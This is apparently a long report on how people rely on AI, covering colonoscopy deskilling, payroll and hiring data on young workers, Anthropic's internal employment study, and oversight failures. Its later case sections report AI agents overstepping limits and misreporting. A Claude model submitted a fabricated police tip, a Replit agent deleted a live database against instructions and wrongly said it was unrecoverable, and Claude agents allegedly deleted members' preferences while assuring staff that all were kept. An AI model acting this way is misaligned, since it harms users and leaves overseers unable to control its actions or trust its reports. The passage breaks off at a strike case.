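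Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Studies of coding agents may therefore be a poor guide to how people rely on AI elsewhere.

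Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted on the AI's guidance in a way that appeared to go against their values, often with later regret. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI. A Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

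Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Positive ratings therefore don't prove that users' reliance was justified.

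Mitchell and colleagues fear a training loop in which careless approvals teach an AI to encourage more carelessness. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this loop. They used a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to get an AI to take over someone's judgement. Selecting more strongly for preferred answers barely changed the share of risky ones, so in this test ordinary preference training neither worsened the problem nor corrected it.

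The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within high-risk subjects, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Greater autonomy does not easily explain the increase either, because people in these conversations still had to read each answer and act on it themselves.

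### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that experienced workers may lose skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

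The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before they received the AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for other differences. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall.

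Workload is one possible explanation for the drop in detection rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* (2025) gives a detection rate of 25.3% for procedures that used AI, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it, or something such as workload or a change in patients lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

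The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. The pattern could also be partly chance, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

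| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last columns was statistically significant. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss, but not with a relative loss as large as the one in the Polish study.

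Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have grown used to waiting for the AI's prompts without forgetting how to find adenomas. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

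In both countries, the AI only marked suspicious spots on a screen, and doctors made every decision. If the Polish decline was real, it came from using an AI with almost no autonomy.

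## What payroll and hiring records show about jobs

Employers all record whom they hire and pay, though they rarely measure how much skill their staff have lost. Payroll and hiring records cover millions of people but almost never show what kind of AI an employer used or whether anyone checked its output.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They find no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

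Young workers are the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

### How the gap is calculated

The main exposure scores come from an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues, which used the language model GPT-4 to rate the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5. The score therefore measures how much time AI could save, not whether it could do the job unsupervised.

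Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this score to divide occupations into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

To see where the 19% comes from, suppose there were 100 young workers in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022 and 100 in the other three. By June 2026, the more exposed group had shrunk to about 89 and the less exposed group had grown to about 110. If the more exposed group had kept pace, it would also have had about 110 workers. It had 21 fewer, which is 19% of 110.

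Nearly half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who trains as a care worker instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones, so such moves can make the gap larger than the number of jobs lost. Even with such moves, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while it rose in every older age group.

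The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Since 2022, rates of hiring and leaving have both fallen across age groups. Among young workers, the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

Base pay has changed little with exposure to AI, although the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Data on occupations can also miss lost pay among people who never enter those occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, instead looks at new graduates by field of study. It finds that for graduates from the most AI-exposed fields, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly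 because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Automating and complementing use

The finding most relevant to autonomy concerns how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by related work and by whether people use AI to automate the task or to complement their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use and on overall use of Claude at the same time. The table, which uses Anthropic's data from March 2025, shows how many percentage points higher or lower employment growth was when one kind of use was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations) higher.

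| Age | More automating use | More complementing use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only the first two automating figures and the complementing figure for ages 41 to 49 are statistically significant. In Anthropic's later data, the automating figure for the youngest group is almost as large, at −8.4, while the complementing figure falls to −1.0, which is indistinguishable from zero. The link between automating use and fewer young workers is therefore fairly stable. The evidence that complementing use goes with more jobs is weaker, and is strongest for workers over 40. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a separate study, with demand for labour falling in occupations prone to automation and rising in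 those where AI was more likely to help people.

The data do not establish that AI eliminates jobs when it works alone and protects them when it works with people, because people may still check work that they have delegated completely. People also tend to delegate whole tasks when AI does them well, so occupations with a lot of automating use may be the ones where AI is most capable. In that case, capability could explain the whole pattern.

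The conversations also come from Claude users in general, not from the employers in the payroll data. A tenant who asks Claude to draft a letter about a deposit may add to the measured use of AI in legal work even though no law firm is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check which firms adopted AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities. They found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

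Timing is another reason to doubt that autonomy explains most of the gap. The gap had already reached 15% in July 2025, about half a year after companies began to market agents heavily. Most of today's gap therefore opened while people mainly used AI through chatbots. It has widened since then as agents spread, but models also became much more capable over the same months.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

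Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. They can rule out some other explanations fairly well. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and adjusting for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates makes almost no difference.

Employment growth for young workers was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge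 that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of that effect.

Employment in the exposed occupations had also followed an unusual path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the reversal was complete by November 2022, and that a return to normal should have stopped there. This is a good argument that a return to normal doesn't explain the whole fall, but it does not show that AI caused the other 17 points.

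Remote work is another possible explanation, because it may make beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. In an earlier update, they found that with the broadest set of adjustments, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes a monthly version of the figures, concludes that the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

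The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is compatible with no difference. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that gap. Young people may also have found work at smaller firms that the sample does not cover.

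Finally, the researchers compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes any shock that affects the whole firm equally. They still found signs of fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but these results were less precise and changed more when the researchers improved their data processing. The decline in openings for young office workers looks real, since several sources show it. AI could account for anywhere from a small part to most of that decline.

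### Firms that adopt AI

Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared firms that adopt AI with firms that do not in 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from January 2021 to March 2026. *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (Kishan, 2026) reports that senior employment at adopting firms rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. Overall, adopters added more jobs than other firms did.

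The overall growth may be more a cause of AI adoption than a result of it, because a growing company has more money to spend on new tools. The shift from junior to senior staff is harder to explain this way, though a firm that already wanted fewer beginners might have been keener to adopt AI.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examines one product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It estimates that adoption reduced quarterly hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40% and did not affect hiring of experienced ones. The number of job postings also fell, but postings stayed open as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them. Before Copilot's launch, 72% of junior technical recruits went into roles that involved a lot of coding. The estimates imply that adoption lowers that share to 52%.

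A 40% fall in hiring reduces employment by a much smaller percentage at first. If a firm with 100 junior engineers used to hire ten each quarter and now hires six, it has four fewer engineers after three months and 16 fewer after a year, assuming that people leave at the same rate. Studies of hiring will therefore find large effects before studies of employment do.

Copilot began as a tool that suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject, and GitHub added agents later. To the extent that hiring fell before then, firms were recruiting fewer beginners even though an experienced programmer still had to approve the AI's work. That would fit the theoretical argument that AI's capability is enough to threaten junior jobs, even without greater autonomy.

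*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no such effect in Denmark. It updated an earlier study by linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. Up to December 2024, workers who used chatbots had the same changes in earnings and hours as those who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

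Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. It is weaker evidence against AI playing any part in the decline, because about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did not promote them, so the comparison is between more and less use. Firms might also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to take over junior work soon, whether or not they have adopted it.

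Humlum and Vestergaard also found some of the new work that optimists predict. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included checking AI output for quality and compliance with rules. Neither hours nor employment rose, so people seem to be doing this checking within their existing hours for now.

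American job advertisements show a similar overall pattern. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in total postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. However, they looked only at totals, so an increase in advertisements for experienced staff could hide a drop in those for beginners.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | Place and period | Result |
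|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, by age | United States, November 2022 to June 2026 | Young workers' employment 19% below trend in exposed occupations |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Staff levels at firms that adopt AI | 41 countries, January 2021 to March 2026 | Senior posts up 6.7%, junior posts down 3% |
| *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* | Hiring at firms that adopt GitHub Copilot | Technical jobs, before and after Copilot's launch | Hiring of junior software engineers down roughly 40% |
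| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | Denmark, to December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab | The mix of occupations in the whole workforce | United States, November 2022 to mid-2026 | No clear break from earlier technologies |

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has tracked the American labour market since ChatGPT's release. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. They found mostly stability in the first 33 months. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that little had changed by June 2026. The mix of jobs was shifting about as fast as it did when computers and the internet spread, and AI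 use had no connection with changes in employment or unemployment.

This is compatible with a large effect on beginners. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample when ChatGPT came out, and about 57% of them, or about 4.2% of all workers in the sample, were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall of 21 for every 100 of these young workers, that would be about 0.9% of total employment. The Yale measure would also show no change if a law firm replaced two trainees with two experienced lawyers, because the number of lawyers would stay the same.

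In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people. Their measure of exposure gives more weight to uses of AI that automate work than to uses that complement it. Unemployment is a poor measure of lost openings, because graduates who settle for other work, such as a café job, still count as employed.

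The choice of starting date can reverse the result. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares average employment in 2017–19 and 2023–26. On its exposure scale from 0 to 3.5, each extra point was associated with 6.3% more growth in men's employment and almost no change in women's. The comparison starts before the pandemic, so it includes the boom in exposed occupations. It also covers all ages, so it gives little weight to beginners.

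Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in both Denmark and the United States, so differences between countries matter less than one might expect. The sharper disagreement is over whether the fall was larger at firms that adopted AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink's continue for another 15 months, during which AI improved considerably. A firm also has much less reason to change its recruitment when staff can choose to use a general chatbot than when it has bought a specialised tool for its programmers.

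AI's effects on jobs appear soonest where clients can stop buying work without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of an online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. At the time, ChatGPT could not act on its own and clients presumably read what it wrote, so these writers lost work to a system with very little autonomy.

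Researchers at the job site Indeed found that advertised pay had risen 5.7% more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since ChatGPT's release, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). Adjusting for seniority and other factors reduced the gap to 2.4%. Part of the original gap therefore reflects a shift towards senior posts, as would happen if firms advertised fewer jobs for beginners.

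### What employers say about job cuts

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the November 2026 total at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German financial news article. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of the total.

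These figures record the reasons employers give publicly, which may differ from their real ones. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Critics call this "AI-washing", and Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) notes that the term is now common in coverage of layoffs. Even a sincere explanation may be incomplete, because firms often introduce AI during a wider reorganisation.

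The monthly numbers are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for only 3,462 cuts in August, and November's figure was more than 16 times October's, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI could not have improved that much in a month, so the jump probably reflects a few large announcements. Some announced cuts may also be years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

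Announced job cuts from all causes fell by 41% compared with the first 11 months of 2025, but more than half of that decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92% from a very high level. The overall decline therefore doesn't settle whether AI is doing much harm. A more basic limitation of the count of AI cuts is that it leaves out people whom firms never hire. If the payroll studies are right that AI mainly reduces openings for beginners, announcements would miss most of the effect even if every employer were honest about its reasons for cutting jobs.

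The reasons employers give are more useful for showing which of them now expect AI to replace staff. Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, notes in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that in November these employers included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Such expectations can prove wrong. Meta, for example, planned smaller teams supported by AI, then scaled back parts of the plan after concerns about productivity, reliability and security.

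Companies announcing job cuts also rarely say whether the AI works alone or helps the remaining staff do more. When the payments company Block announced plans in February to cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, chief executive Jack Dorsey said AI allowed smaller teams to accomplish more. That could describe agents working without supervision, or employees who use AI all day and check everything it produces.

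## Case reports from one company and from failed oversight

Anthropic has published figures on both its hiring and its staff's use of AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, AI usage data, staff surveys and 17 interviews. It reports fewer openings for beginners and more agent output than staff have time to read.

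### Fewer beginners at a growing company

Juniors' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that the company nonetheless tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff than before.

Such fast growth makes it hard to convert the percentages into numbers of people. If technical hiring also tripled, a drop in the junior share from 27% to 9% would leave the number of juniors hired unchanged. Anthropic probably employs more technical juniors than it did a year earlier. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of a workforce that had tripled, so there are now about 275 technical employees for every 100 a year earlier. Even if 21 of the original 100 were junior, about 39 of the 275 would be junior now, at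 14%.

The jobs displaced are therefore openings that would otherwise have existed. If juniors had kept their old share, the company would have hired 18 more of them in every 100 technical hires. It also advertised far fewer junior posts after December 2025, so it did not simply add senior posts to its usual number of junior ones.

According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, discussion of needing fewer juniors began in January 2026, as engineering and research teams came to rely on Anthropic's model, Claude, to write code and find bugs. By April those teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a company survey of managers that month, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Because these managers decide whom to hire, their answers are more useful than a public announcement of job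 cuts, though managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI.

The company's rising fame could also explain part of the shift, because experienced people who would once have ignored a small start-up now apply. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a different reason in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He says experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

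Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, infers that Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks juniors used to do, but does not yet trust them to work as independently as a senior engineer. If that is right, beginners lost openings to agents that still needed a lot of direction, so greater autonomy does not seem to have been necessary to displace them. More autonomy would then threaten the senior posts that Anthropic is now filling.

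Existing staff at Anthropic have mostly changed jobs instead of losing them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a design team that wrote short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. The team began using AI for this work in spring 2026 and then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Anthropic is building a system to identify threatened roles early.

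None of this helps people outside the company. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes Wilmers and colleagues: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with." They also call for government retraining and income support.

### Agents waiting for people

By August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in research teams. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article, notes that these figures exclude agents that run entirely on their own. At these ratios, an employee who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of agent work ten minutes of attention, or about three minutes in research teams.

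Yet agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, they were waiting for instructions, decisions, feedback or approval. Employees were not necessarily too busy to answer for all of that time. If the count includes nights, an agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning adds 15 hours of waiting. Hochstein also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

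Even so, a company that sees its agents idle for most of a session has a reason to let them stop less often. Fewer stops would increase both the agents' output and their autonomy, leaving people with even more to check.

Employees already can't read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading it all would take even non-technical employees half their work week, based on the number of words the agents produced and an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute. The estimates vary widely by department.

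| Department | Hours a week needed to read all agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output. But much of what an agent writes is probably routine, such as notes on which files it has opened, and leaving those notes unread is no more careless than not checking a $20 refund. The reading times show how selective people have to be, but not whether they choose the right parts to read.

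Some of the employees' work is now managing this volume, which the study calls *meta-work*: setting up agents, writing their standing instructions, building tools to monitor them, and arranging for one agent to review another. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. In an April survey, 20% of staff said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

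This is at least partly the new supervisory work that optimists predicted. But the 22% is a share of sessions with Claude, not of working hours, and it includes setting up agents as well as checking them. Employees are also automating the supervision. One of Hochstein's examples is an agent that sorts requests from other agents so that a person sees fewer of them.

Sorting the agents' requests is useful because they all look alike. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. Approval fatigue becomes more likely when nothing marks the few requests that deserve a careful look.

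The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20% in a year, and by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Infobae reports that the company attributes this to the need to meet in person to confirm decisions that one person used to make alone. Growth probably contributed too, since a company three times the size has more people to coordinate.

### Whether the checking works

Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved batches of changes) per engineer rose about fivefold, contracts processed per legal employee roughly tripled, and invoices per accounts employee rose 1.4-fold. To separate AI's effect from the company's growth, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet adopted them. The adopters' output rose sharply after they adopted. But they may have been starting larger projects at the same time, and more code is not necessarily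 more useful code.

The study also compared the quality of code written by agents and by hand, measured by how much of it was deleted or reversed within 90 days. Comparing work by the same employee in the same month and the same part of the codebase, it found no statistically significant difference.

That is reassuring about errors people notice, but it is much weaker evidence about overreliance, because code with an unnoticed error stays in place and counts as good code. If engineers had become careless about silent defects, like those most programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the reversal rate could stay the same or even fall.

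In an earlier staff study described in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some employees feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. Some also reported fewer chances for mentoring because colleagues now took their questions to Claude first. Juniors who do get hired may therefore learn less from senior staff than juniors used to. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, and other employees in the study were happy to care only about results.

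### An unusual employer

Anthropic is a poor guide to how common these changes are. Its staff are unusually good at using AI and face strong pressure to use it. One described an "eternal pressure" to "move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything". Much of their work is software, which agents do well and which automatic tests can partly check. A company that triples in size can also find new roles for people whose tasks disappear, which an insurer with flat sales could not do as easily. Wilmers and colleagues caution that other employers cannot copy many of Anthropic's practices.

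Anthropic sells the agents it describes and is preparing to list its shares, so it benefits from figures that make the agents look productive. The decline in junior hiring is awkward publicity, but it also makes the agents look capable. Two of the four researchers work elsewhere, at MIT and the software company Atlassian, which is some safeguard against bias, but the data are Anthropic's own.

The study calls the company a possible leading indicator. It may well be one for the direction of junior hiring in software, where the payroll records show the same trend. It is less informative about oversight elsewhere, because a hospital or a small shop that adopts agents will have fewer people who can build monitoring tools.

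### A false tip about a murder

A company that studies its own agents can still miss what one of them does. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved murder. The page gave no description of a suspect, but the model filled in the tip form, stating that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page.

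No person had to approve the form that the model submitted to a real police department. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly prohibit sending forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and was not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions failed because their writers had not foreseen this situation, and there was no other safeguard to prevent the submission.

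Anthropic's own review found the submission on 28 September, ten weeks later. The harm was small because the police system's automatic spam filter had caught the message at once, so it never reached the department's crime centre. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

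Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other forms that its models submitted by mistake. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases to be minimal. In one test, the same model was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which limits what an agent can affect even when no one is monitoring it.

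Autonomy mattered here. If the model had drafted the tip and waited for approval, almost anyone who read it would have rejected it. But a tired reviewer facing thousands of such exercises might have approved it along with the rest.

### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers have made similar errors with systems that cannot submit anything themselves. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, and the filing cited six court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed it without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

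Two people were supposed to check. One of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, accepted its answer, and believed he had checked. This was overreliance, since looking the case up in a legal database would have taken a few minutes, and failing to do so led to a fine and public humiliation. It also illustrates Catalini and colleagues' warning about using AI to verify AI, because the case had come from ChatGPT in the first place.

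Others did the same despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025, and the total has grown since. The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the count.

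It does establish that a human signature is not enough to keep errors out of filings. A chatbot with almost no autonomy produced these errors, and in each case a person chose to file them.

### Coding agents and lost instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

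Lemkin was supposed to approve changes as the human in the loop, but only a written instruction enforced that role, and the agent could fail to follow it. A setting that pauses the run until someone approves, like the one in OpenAI's documentation, does not depend on the agent's compliance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode.

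Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relays the matchmaking company Keeper's account of a more recent dispute, over instructions that got lost among several agents. In October 2026, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference that members had stated about a partner's looks, unless it made matching less accurate. Two helper agents then set aside preferences about ethnicity and skin tone. A reviewing agent recommended that a person decide, but another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences before anyone did.

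According to Keeper, the messages its staff received did not reveal the change. Claude had told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, and it removed mention of them when it shortened an update for managers. In November it drafted a message assuring the lead that every preference was included. Of the members who had described the looks they wanted, about 6.5% lost all of those preferences, in some cases because the software discarded a whole entry over one phrase about skin tone.

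This account comes from one side. Keeper's founder, Jake Kozloski, asked a rival company's AI to look for sabotage by Claude, and the same AI summarised the timeline. Anthropic rejects the claim that Claude sabotages users' code. But if the timeline is accurate, supervision failed whether or not there was sabotage, because people were checking reports about the work when the problem was visible only in the work itself. Even a clear summary does not let readers object to a decision it leaves out.

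### Job cuts that a bank reversed

Managers can also over-rely on an AI system by misjudging how much work it has taken over. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal. It argued that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not considered everything relevant, and let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

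Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week only weakly supported the decision. Spread over 45 people, that is about nine calls a day each, which is not many for someone who answers phones full-time. The bank was supposed to check whether the remaining staff could handle the remaining calls, but apparently did not check this well enough before announcing the redundancies.

The error came to light because the workers who lost their jobs knew about it and had a union. That supports the view that job losses provoke more resistance than unnoticed errors do. The same check would not have worked if the bank had instead left 45 vacancies unfilled, because nobody would have had a job to ask for back.

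The case shows that an employer can displace people because of what it believes an AI does, before it knows whether that belief is true. It does not show that voice bots cannot replace staff, since the bot of 2025 was much weaker than current systems and the bank may have made the same cuts later without any announcement.

### The school strike in Minab

The most serious case is also the least settled. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

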